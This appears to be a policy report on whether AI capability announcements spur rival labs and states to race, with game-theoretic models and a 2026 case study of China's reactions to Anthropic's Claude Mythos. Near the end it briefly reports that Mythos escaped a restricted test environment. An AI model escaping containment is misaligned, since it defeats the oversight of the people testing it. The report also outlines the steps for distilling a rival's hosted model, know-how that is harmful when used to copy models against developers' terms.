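In Ding's example, 20% of evaluations find evidence of danger. Of the laboratories with such evidence, 70% are advanced, compared with 10% of those without it. B gains 10 from accelerating if A is advanced and nothing if A isn't. Both c and h are 3, so the threshold u is (3 + 3 − 0) / (10 − 0), or 60%. Pursuit lowers an advanced laboratory's payoff by 3 and any other laboratory's by 1. Reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 12.

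Suppose the return to reporting is 4. If B never accelerated, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often, and 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones. B would then want to accelerate, because that share is above its threshold of 60%. But if B always accelerated, an advanced laboratory would report only when its cost was below 1, while any other would report when its cost was below 3. Only about 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, and B would no longer want to accelerate. In equilibrium, B accelerates after 60.61% of warnings, which keeps the advanced share at 60% and leaves B indifferent between accelerating and not.

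Ding also works through a version in which potential rivals have different costs of accelerating. Each laboratory then makes a definite choice instead of picking its schedule at random, and the chance of pursuit rises smoothly as the warning becomes stronger evidence of progress.

The table compares this case with a higher return and with a case in which A can also report confidentially.

| | Return of 4, public warnings only | Return of 7, public warnings only | Return of 4, with a confidential channel |
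|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report their evidence | 18.18% | 33.33% | 31.25% |
| Other laboratories that report their evidence | 28.28% | 50.00% | 32.64% |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 60.00% | 60.87% | 60.00% |
| Chance of pursuit after a public warning | 60.61% | 100% | 8.33% |
| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.0244 | +0.0767 | −0.1593 |

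The changes in accident risk are small partly because most projects produce no warning. Ding's inputs imply an overall accident probability of 3.6% if nobody can issue a warning. He chose the numbers for illustration, so the direction of each change matters more than its size.

In the example, raising the return from 4 to 7 produces many more warnings but increases the overall risk. The defenders' response to a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but if B accelerates, that adds 4. A warning therefore reduces risk on average only if B accelerates less than 75% of the time. Warnings stop helping once the return exceeds 4.95, and risk is lowest at a return of 2.475.

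Only 0.75 of A's return comes from its own protection against an accident, and the rest is outside reward. Ding proves that without any outside reward, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident, even though they sometimes provoke pursuit. A would suffer from the accident too, so it would gain nothing from a warning that made one more likely. Publicity weakens this guarantee. If Anthropic's warning was partly marketing, as Altman described it, then the company's willingness to publish it is weaker evidence that the warning made anyone safer.

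The confidential channel reaches fewer defenders, so it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3 and gives A a return of 3.75 instead of 4. An advanced laboratory loses 0.25 by using it but avoids provoking B. If B accelerates after 8.33% of public warnings, the expected loss from a public warning is also 0.25 (8.33% of 3), so an advanced laboratory does equally well with either channel. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so confidentially. If B accelerated any more often, all of them would report confidentially, and public warnings would no longer give B a reason to accelerate.

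In all three cases, about 60% of public warnings come from advanced laboratories. A regulator who read only the public warnings could barely tell the three cases apart, even though pursuit ranges from rare to certain. Ding suggests comparing the public warnings with confidential evaluation records that laboratories must keep.

### What decides the direction

Ding's results depend on B still being able to catch up with A. He defines the advanced stage as one that leaves B a commercial opportunity to do so, which is why v_H is larger than v_L. If B could no longer catch an advanced A, v_H would be smaller than v_L, and news of progress would discourage B. Advanced laboratories would then have an extra reason to issue warnings, much like the firms that Shao, Wu and Zhang study. So anyone using the model to predict whether a particular announcement will speed up a rival first has to judge whether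 the rival believes it can catch up.

The model also leaves out several features of real releases. For example, a warning in the model gives no direct information about performance, but Anthropic published benchmark results with its warning in April. In the numerical example, if B were certain that A was advanced, it would always accelerate, because it would gain 4 by doing so.

The model also doesn't let B use A's AI system, collect its outputs or steal its weights, any of which could make catching up cheaper and so lower the threshold for pursuit. B can't respond defensively either. After Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded its own programme giving cyber defenders access to its models, but Ding warns against counting purely defensive moves like this as pursuit. He also says that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Both players in the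 model are companies, so applying it to governments requires further assumptions.

### How states behave when they know each other's strength

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous technology, such as powerful AI or a new biological weapon. Each state has a fixed research capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety. The winner deploys the technology, and any disaster harms both states equally. Because a state in this model can go faster only by cutting safety, the results concern the danger of a race and not the size of research budgets.

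How much a small advantage matters depends on what Emery-Xu and colleagues call decisiveness. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' levels of performance and m now stands for decisiveness, the first state wins with probability

e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂)).

A performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 52% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and about a 99% chance when it is 50. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a state loses if its rival wins safely.

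When both states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. Public knowledge is more dangerous than each state knowing only its own capability when decisiveness and enmity are both high, but safer when decisiveness is low. In one set of examples, the change happens at a decisiveness of 6. States that don't even know their own capability never run more risk than states that know only their own, because they can't tell whether cutting safety would help them.

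The effect of a small capability gap is clearest in the extreme case where the better performer always wins. The leader then sets its safety level, from 0 to 1, at the gap divided by enmity, capped at 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If the gap is only 0.09, it chooses 0.1, and the chance rises to 90%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both directions with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that factories were turning them out "like sausages". The United States built missiles rapidly, and by the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have slowed that race. By contrast, the launch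 of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed that the competition was close. President Eisenhower had given little priority to speed in the American satellite programme, but he changed course after Sputnik, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

Another cited case is South Africa, which secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. This is weaker evidence that secrecy prevents a race, since few of South Africa's neighbours could have built a bomb anyway. The missile and satellite cases fit the theory better, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they don't test it.

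Emery-Xu and colleagues compare cases where both states' capabilities are public with cases where neither state's are. An AI announcement usually reveals only one side's capabilities, so the rival learns how advanced the leader is, while the leader may remain unsure about the rival. In this respect, an announcement is closer to Kocourek's race after one firm has revealed its breakthrough.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. When the states are nearly equal, both race unless they consider a loss of control over AI harmful enough. Greater certainty that superintelligence can be built also encourages racing. A convincing demonstration could make states more certain, so Choi's "why not me?" effect may well apply to governments. The model's exact boundaries between racing and pausing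 are less reliable because they depend on an assumed 15% chance of catastrophe whenever a state races.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found that mutual restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. They studied two firms that might both hold back to avoid a shared disaster, and they suggest that the results might also apply to the United States and China. A firm that can hide new capabilities until it deploys them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. A government worried that an announcement will make a rival speed up therefore can't assume that silence is safe, especially if it hopes for an agreement to slow down.

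### Sharing discoveries so that a laggard does not race

A leader could share some of its progress, rather than hide it, in return for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this bargain between two states. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while they promise not to build nuclear weapons.

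Both states can fund research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. Eventually a discovery leads to transformative AI, which gives its owner a lasting advantage and does lasting harm to the other state. Nobody knows in advance how many discoveries it will take to reach transformative AI.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap stays the same. If the laggard resumes research or the leader stops sharing, both go back to racing. While the bargain holds, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, the laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents.

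The leader could offer money instead, but the laggard would have good reason to distrust a promise of regular payments, because the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. If the leader made a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and resume racing. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a return to the race, and that threat gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain. Stafford and Trager show that the bargain can sometimes work even when the states can't monitor each other perfectly.

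If the smaller discoveries on the way to transformative AI are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up, as in the patent-race model by Fudenberg and colleagues. If they are valuable in themselves, the laggard keeps researching even when it has almost no chance of reaching transformative AI first. A bargain may then be possible only when the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the laggard refuses the bargain when it is one discovery behind, because it has too good a chance of winning. Both states accept when the gap is two. At three or more, the leader refuses because it no longer fears being overtaken. If the smaller discoveries are valuable enough, no gap makes a bargain possible.

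Stafford and Trager point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty as evidence that states can make such deals. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. They acknowledge that alliances also helped, because some states rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. They also acknowledge that critics think civilian assistance helped weapons technology spread. Civilian and military uses of AI would be harder to separate, since the same model can serve both.

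Publishing an older model's weights resembles this bargain in that the leader shares older technology and keeps its newest, but the leader asks for nothing in return. A rival can use the weights and keep racing, and the leader can't withdraw them as punishment.

### From firms to states

A firm can abandon a patent race and make something else, but a state that leaves an AI race still has to contend with the winner. It may keep spending because even second-best AI helps its intelligence services or would increase an attacker's losses. A state is therefore less likely than a firm to stop when it can't catch the leader, although it may shift more of its effort to defence.

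In Ding's model, confirming that a capability is dangerous makes B more cautious because B fears an accident. But a military planner who learns that an AI model can break into foreign computers may see it as a useful weapon. Suppose confirmation gives B no added reason for caution, so that h falls from 3 to 0 in the numerical example and nothing else changes. The threshold u then falls from 60% to 30%. With the return to reporting still at 4, B accelerates after every warning instead of after 61% of them. If B wanted the dangerous capability, the threshold would be lower still.

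Ding's laboratory A keeps quiet partly because it would lose business if B caught up. But an American developer with no customers in China may lose little when a Chinese state programme speeds up, while the American government may consider that a serious loss. The developer's interests would then lead it to announce more than its government would like.

Confidential reporting might reduce this conflict, but Ding's channel depends on B not seeing the reports. A rival government could learn what was reported through its intelligence services, or from the visible traces defenders leave when they patch widely used software. And if the developer publicly announces the model that found the flaws, keeping the details of those flaws confidential doesn't hide the developer's progress.

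Ding assumes that the rival, B, isn't already going as fast as it can. B would prefer to keep its planned pace without a warning, so a warning can change its plans. If a rival state already spends as much as it usefully can on frontier AI, an announcement may change what it works on but can't make it work much faster. To identify pursuit, Ding recommends comparing what a rival did after a warning with its earlier computing and release schedules.

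## How rival states responded to ChatGPT, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos

Governments rarely publish enough about their plans to allow the before-and-after comparison that Ding recommends. But for a few well-known AI releases, the public record shows what the developer revealed, what the rival state did next, and some of what that state had planned before the release.

### AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

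DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and many accounts treat the plan as a reaction to the matches. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment".

The dates support a weaker link between AlphaGo and the national plan. Beijing made AI one of eleven priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, eight months before the match against Lee Sedol, and officials are unlikely to have written the whole national plan in the two months after Ke lost. AlphaGo may have made the plan more ambitious or helped it win support from senior politicians. This would still count as pursuit, but of a goal Beijing had already chosen.

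OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening in China, where the government had launched a comprehensive AI plan five years earlier, according to the Stanford University study *Beyond DeepSeek*, from DigiChina. The Chinese search company Baidu released a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023. Baidu had been training its Ernie language models since 2019, so ChatGPT probably affected the timing and form of the product more than the research behind it. In October 2022, the United States had given China another reason for urgency by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment and the most powerful chips for training language models. A Chinese official who decided in 2023 that the country needed its own models could have been reacting to ChatGPT or to the export restrictions.

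In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised Americans by releasing R1, which matched recent American reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, describe the reaction as something of a panic. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited it as a reason to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

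Yet Amodei also argued that R1 was about as good as the existing trend would have predicted, so by his account it wasn't much of a surprise. OpenAI had announced a stronger model, o3, a few weeks earlier. American spending is also weak evidence of pursuit. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, one day after R1 came out, so they must have planned it beforehand.

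Chip controls are meant to slow a rival down, so they don't fit under deterrence, deflection or pursuit. "Obstruction" seems the right word for them. A government can obstruct a rival instead of speeding up its own AI development, or do both.

Goldstein and Salib thought the panic led to the wrong conclusion. They argued that evidence of China catching up should have made the United States less keen to race. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, against an opponent who starts at the beginning, should run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel the race if they can. The argument is weaker if having a lead in AI makes it easier to extend that lead, though Goldstein and Salib reply that level rivals still gain little from their first steps, because each can match the other. The argument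 also depends on a deal that both sides trust. Without one, closely matched states are the ones that Emery-Xu and colleagues expect to cut safety to get ahead.

### Shut out of Glasswing

Anthropic named no Chinese partners when it announced Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a newsletter's collection of early Chinese commentary, describes the mood as slightly grudging respect and reports that few observers loudly doubted Anthropic's claims about the model.

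Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, expected developers that trail the leaders to suffer if the best models were no longer on sale, because they could no longer distil those models and would struggle even to learn how they worked. It also imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies that wanted Mythos to defend them. An anonymous security researcher joked that half the people in internet security should jump into a river, but thought it sensible to start with Glasswing, since large companies could then check their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

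China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC made the most detailed complaint. Chinese banks, energy companies, hospitals and government offices use a lot of open-source software and common operating systems, and Mythos had found serious flaws in such software. Glasswing members would learn of the flaws and fix them quickly. Chinese companies would have to find and fix them alone, which would cost more and leave their systems exposed for longer. IDC also expected the gap between Chinese and foreign security tools to widen.

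Part of this complaint is probably overstated. When a Glasswing member fixes open-source software and publishes the fix, Chinese users can install it too. They are still at a disadvantage until the fix is published, and they can't use Mythos to search for flaws in software that only Chinese companies maintain. So IDC's analysts were objecting to the restriction as well as to the capability. A general release would have helped Chinese defenders, but it would also have helped anyone who wanted to attack them.

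At a closed-door meeting in Singapore that spring, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials to share Mythos, and they refused. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hosted the meeting as a "Track 2" dialogue, an unofficial exchange of the kind that often prepares for formal talks. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and White House National Security Council officials reacted with alarm, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

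If the officials were right about Beijing, one of China's earliest responses was to ask for the model, which would have been much cheaper than building one. It is hard to tell from the request what China would have done with the model, because access would have helped defenders, hackers and planners alike.

### Calls for a Chinese Mythos

On June 24 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a conference in Beijing that Mythos was a "cyber nuclear weapon". He said American organisations could use it to scan Chinese systems for flaws, while China couldn't even get a glimpse of it. He wanted a Chinese equivalent that would provide a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability" (Shen 2026, *Mutually assured disruption?*).

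Zhou used the language of deterrence but did not claim that Mythos had deterred China. He concluded from the demonstration that China should build an equivalent and use it to deter others. Altman's phrase "fear-based marketing" fits Zhou at least as well as it fits Anthropic, because Zhou also had something to sell. 360 unveiled two counterparts to Mythos in late June, as Zafar (2026) notes in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft*.

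ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a much wider effort. Security firms at a conference presented TuLongFeng, an AI agent that looks for flaws and simulates break-ins, and YiTianZhen, an automated defence system. Technology firms and state-backed bodies started Rock Shield, an initiative to make Chinese software platforms work together. Xidian University formed a training alliance with eight regional universities and companies including Huawei, QiAnXin and Alibaba. The alliance opened a testing ground for simulated network warfare, and a Xidian team released an AI model for cryptography research.

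ChinaTechNews presents all this as a response to AI-driven warfare, and to Mythos in particular. The security agents could be a response to Mythos, since a company can build an agent fairly quickly on top of an existing model. The rest is less likely to be, because it would be hard to organise eight universities, several large companies and a new testing ground in under twelve weeks. The organisers may have linked an existing project to a threat that was in the news.

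The mobilisation isn't evidence of a shift from attack to defence either, because TuLongFeng and the testing ground are useful for both. Singapore isn't a rival of the United States, yet its Cyber Security Agency sent formal notices to every operator of critical infrastructure, asking boards to reassess the threat from AI, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*. Any exposed country might strengthen its defences after such a warning, whatever it was doing with its offensive capabilities.

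### Did Chinese developers speed up?

A convincing demonstration can also discourage a rival that is behind. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair" (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Leaders of top Chinese labs had complained about their lack of computing power even before April, and some had said they might never catch up.

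The Chinese developers Z.ai, Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek all released new models between June and mid-September, although in the simplest patent-race model a firm in their position gives up. Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk in June that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. In August, Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 had outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark, as Semafor reported in *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Amodei had said in the spring that Chinese systems might be six to twelve months behind Mythos, so on this one measure they caught up sooner than he expected.

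That looks like pursuit, but Amodei may have underestimated how close Z.ai already was. Z.ai may also have kept to its old schedule and picked Mythos for the comparison because it was widely discussed. Z.ai had released its previous model in June, leaving only about two months between releases for any change of plan.

Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote in a blog post on September 13 that other companies' models would improve whether or not he slowed down, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and said this would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Irene Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* that the post went viral in China and that most online comments supported it.

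Liu chose DeepSeek because he distrusted closed American companies, so Mythos probably didn't cause that distrust. A restricted release could still strengthen such distrust, because someone who thinks everyone should have the best AI will see a model reserved for a list of mostly American companies as proof that it is justified. A developer can therefore motivate a rival's engineers by withholding a model, even if the model itself gives them no technical help.

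### China considers limits on its own models

By June Chinese officials were also discussing who should have access to China's best models. On July 7 Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had led meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, including to models that users can download (Knobloch, *Beijing considering restricting access to China's leading AI models*). The limits might apply only to future models. Officials also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology a national security offence and controlling who could fund Chinese start-ups.

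Two of Reuters' sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that the US government could use it against Chinese interests. That makes Mythos a plausible cause of the discussions, but Beijing had been tightening control over AI for months. The commerce ministry began investigating Meta's purchase of the Chinese start-up Manus in January, three months before the Mythos announcement, and the government vetoed the deal at the end of April. In May it extended travel restrictions on AI specialists. The same month, Chinese legal experts proposed three tiers of rules for open models, under which developers would keep the most capable ones private or release them only inside China.

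In June, Washington temporarily barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's top models, which showed how a government could control access. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing wanted a similar power because it had no standard way to block a model before release or choose who could use it. Trivium also notes that if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, Americans without access to the best American models could use it to attack China. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) places the proposal in a long series of tit-for-tat trade restrictions that had previously covered mostly chips and other physical goods. In both accounts, China was reacting to American policy at least as much as to an American model.

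ChinaTalk's writers disagreed in July about what Beijing would do if a Chinese company built a model comparable to Mythos. One gave a 65% chance to a restricted release like Glasswing, starting with ministries and trusted companies. Another thought the government would most likely keep the model secret, and put the chance of that at 45%. A third thought an ordinary open release was as likely as a restricted one like Glasswing. All of them knew China well and had the same evidence, so the reactions up to July can't have shown clearly what Beijing would do.

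On October 16, China formally proposed banning or restricting exports of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, as Chan (2026) reported in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents for defence and critical infrastructure. Models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could face restrictions. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters.

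The draft is narrower than the July reports suggested. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access through an API, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On October 22 an account linked to state media said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). Beijing thus wants to supervise the transfer of a model while letting foreigners keep using it as a service. Shevlane made the same distinction between copying a model and using it. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

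### Complaints from officials in August and September

In early August, Chinese officials saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The same people said Beijing wasn't preparing immediate action against Anthropic or other American developers. Officials were drawing up possible responses, such as sanctions or restricted-entity listings, in case the United States acted against Chinese AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions in July over alleged theft of American AI technology.

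The tone hardened on August 30, when Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, accused Anthropic of bad behaviour and set conditions for AI talks. The United States would first have to prove that its own companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The post also called for both sides to agree on a line between real security threats and "mere technological competition", according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

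In mid-September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in an article about threats from AI that Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He warned of serious risks to the country's critical infrastructure, but Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* that he didn't allege anyone had used either model against China. The first of the six risks he listed was to political and ideological security, including from rumours made with generative AI. He also criticised export controls and "closed-source ecosystems".

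The complaints are consistent with one another if the aim was to get American restrictions lifted. A government that wants access to Mythos, fewer export controls and a stronger position in negotiations has a good reason to describe Mythos as frightening. The fear may also be real, since Chen's ministry presumably knows better than most how valuable a good tool for finding software flaws is.

### Did Mythos restart the US–China talks?

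The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) recalls in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Later that year both sides agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Official talks on AI risks then stopped for about two years.

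On April 24, 2026, seventeen days after the Mythos announcement, a US Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May. After the visit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue. Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published in Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

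The dialogue took longer to arrange than the four to eight weeks Bessent had estimated. After Trump and Xi met again in September, the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November the presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should be "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this.

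American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted the spring discussions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, said he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but it hadn't seemed very interested until "the past few weeks". That May, an essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese foreign policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of fast-growing risks that the two countries should manage together.

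But some Chinese experts had wanted talks before they heard of Mythos. In January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving the official dialogue, and in February the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic risks. Singer also notes that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Trump's visit would have given the two sides a chance to discuss AI even without Mythos.

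So Mythos probably affected the timing, and its clearest effect was on Washington. The Trump administration went from indifference to proposing a channel, while at least part of the Chinese policy community had been open to talks all along. Models of disclosure mostly cover what a rival learns, but in this case the developer also alarmed its own government, which then had a reason to approach the rival. Geopolitechs suggests the reason was that Chinese developers would catch up if only American ones had to wait for safety reviews, and that terrorists and criminals could get equivalent models from China if only America locked its strongest ones away.

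The link to Mythos is harder to trace by September. By then Chinese models had nearly caught up on some tests, Bessent was threatening sanctions, and an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face had led OpenAI to promise a technical report. Any of these could have made an incident channel more attractive.

Chinese officials' language about AI also changed during the year. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that AI must always remain under human control. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of Carnegie called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Mythos may have contributed to the change, since Anthropic had reported that the model escaped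 from a restricted test environment. But in August Chinese officials had expressed a different fear, that Americans would stay in control of Mythos and use it against China.

### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes rumour

The clearest recent example of pursuit involves two American companies. Rumours about work that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge had not yet published prompted OpenAI to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI published a solution on September 8, 2026, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026).

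This case avoids several of the problems with the Chinese cases. OpenAI itself gave the order of events, so nobody has to infer its motive from what anonymous officials say. OpenAI also began a targeted effort within days of the rumour, which is good evidence that the rumour mattered, even though the company already had the agents and might have attempted the problem eventually.

It's less clear how much OpenAI learned. Buckmaster says that the company took up the method after hearing of his work, which would mean it learned which method to use. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that the prompts he had typed into its coding tool during the previous two months couldn't have influenced its model. If OpenAI is right, it needed only the news that somebody had succeeded, a nearly pure case of Choi's "why not me?" effect.

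In November, after losing the race to publish, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of a harder version, in which the fluid develops infinite speeds without any outside force. A state that needed new chips or a new training run probably couldn't react to a rumour as fast as OpenAI did. But one that already had a strong model could give it a new task in an afternoon, such as searching for flaws in a particular country's software.

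### Looking for restraint

If Mythos had deterred China, Chinese hackers would have called off some operations because they expected Glasswing members to have closed the security holes. Nobody publishes a count of Chinese state cyber operations, and Beijing routinely denies conducting them. Chen's article didn't mention any. Martin recalls that documents leaked earlier in 2026 appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, but they don't show what happened after April. Even a fall in detected intrusions wouldn't prove that Mythos had deterred China, because hackers might have become better at hiding.

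There are a few signs of other kinds of restraint. Beijing held off from punishing Anthropic in August, but the people who disclosed this also said that China wanted a warm atmosphere before Xi's visit. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 a staged release, according to AI Safety in China. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in October. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot kept most of the gain. Both companies limited what outsiders could do with their models but continued to develop more capable ones. A developer worried about criminals or its own regulators might have set similar limits even without Mythos.

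The lack of a comparison weakens every other conclusion too, because nobody can observe how China would have behaved if Anthropic had built Mythos without announcing it. Anthropic might not have been able to keep the model secret anyway, since documents describing the new class of model leaked through *Fortune*. In the same months, the White House accused Chinese actors of distilling American models on an industrial scale, Washington restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models, and the two presidents prepared for a summit. A Chinese official could have cited any of these as a reason to tighten control over AI.

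Most of the accounts of motives come from people who had an interest in making Mythos look important. Zhou was selling an alternative, Chinese officials wanted access, and American officials were explaining why they had changed their minds about talks. The commerce ministry, which called its export controls routine, had an interest in making Mythos look less important. Many of these speakers were responding to one another, so their statements are not independent evidence.

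The record shows that the leading Chinese developers didn't stop after Mythos was announced, and that withholding the model from China didn't prevent a Chinese reaction. Finding out whether the announcement made anyone go faster would require internal records, such as the release date Z.ai had set for GLM-5.3 before April 7 and any later change to it.

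## What rivals can copy through hosted access

Z.ai may have closed part of the gap with Mythos by distilling other American models (training on their outputs). Hosting a model protects its weights but can't prevent distillation, because the developer sells the outputs. Distilling a competitor's model was at first a breach of the developers' terms of service, but during 2026 it also became a subject of dispute between governments.

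### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. When Google researchers developed the technique in 2015, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Hosted language models don't reveal enough of those probabilities, so today's students mostly learn from the teacher's text. The method itself is legitimate. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, gives the example of Google, which distils its fast Gemini Flash models from its larger Gemini models.

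A rival that wants to copy a skill, such as fixing bugs in software, goes through roughly four steps:

1. It writes a large number of prompts that exercise the skill and sends them to the teacher.
2. It saves the answers. The most useful ones include the teacher's reasoning trace, which is the working it writes out before its final answer, or a record of the teacher using tools to finish a long task.
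3. It throws out wrong or badly formatted answers, sometimes by asking the teacher to mark them.
4. It fine-tunes its own model, meaning that it continues the model's training on the answers that are left.

During fine-tuning the student predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If the answer consists of tokens t₁ to tₙ, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

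−[log p(t₁ | prompt) + log p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. The total falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

Distillation gives the rival the teacher model's behaviour but not its weights, and the rival needs a reasonably good model to start from. Toner told the Senate that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of training but can't be used to steal a model wholesale. Queries can occasionally reveal weights too. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models through the API for less than $20, and OpenAI then changed the API to prevent this.

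### What transfers, and what takes the rival's own computing power

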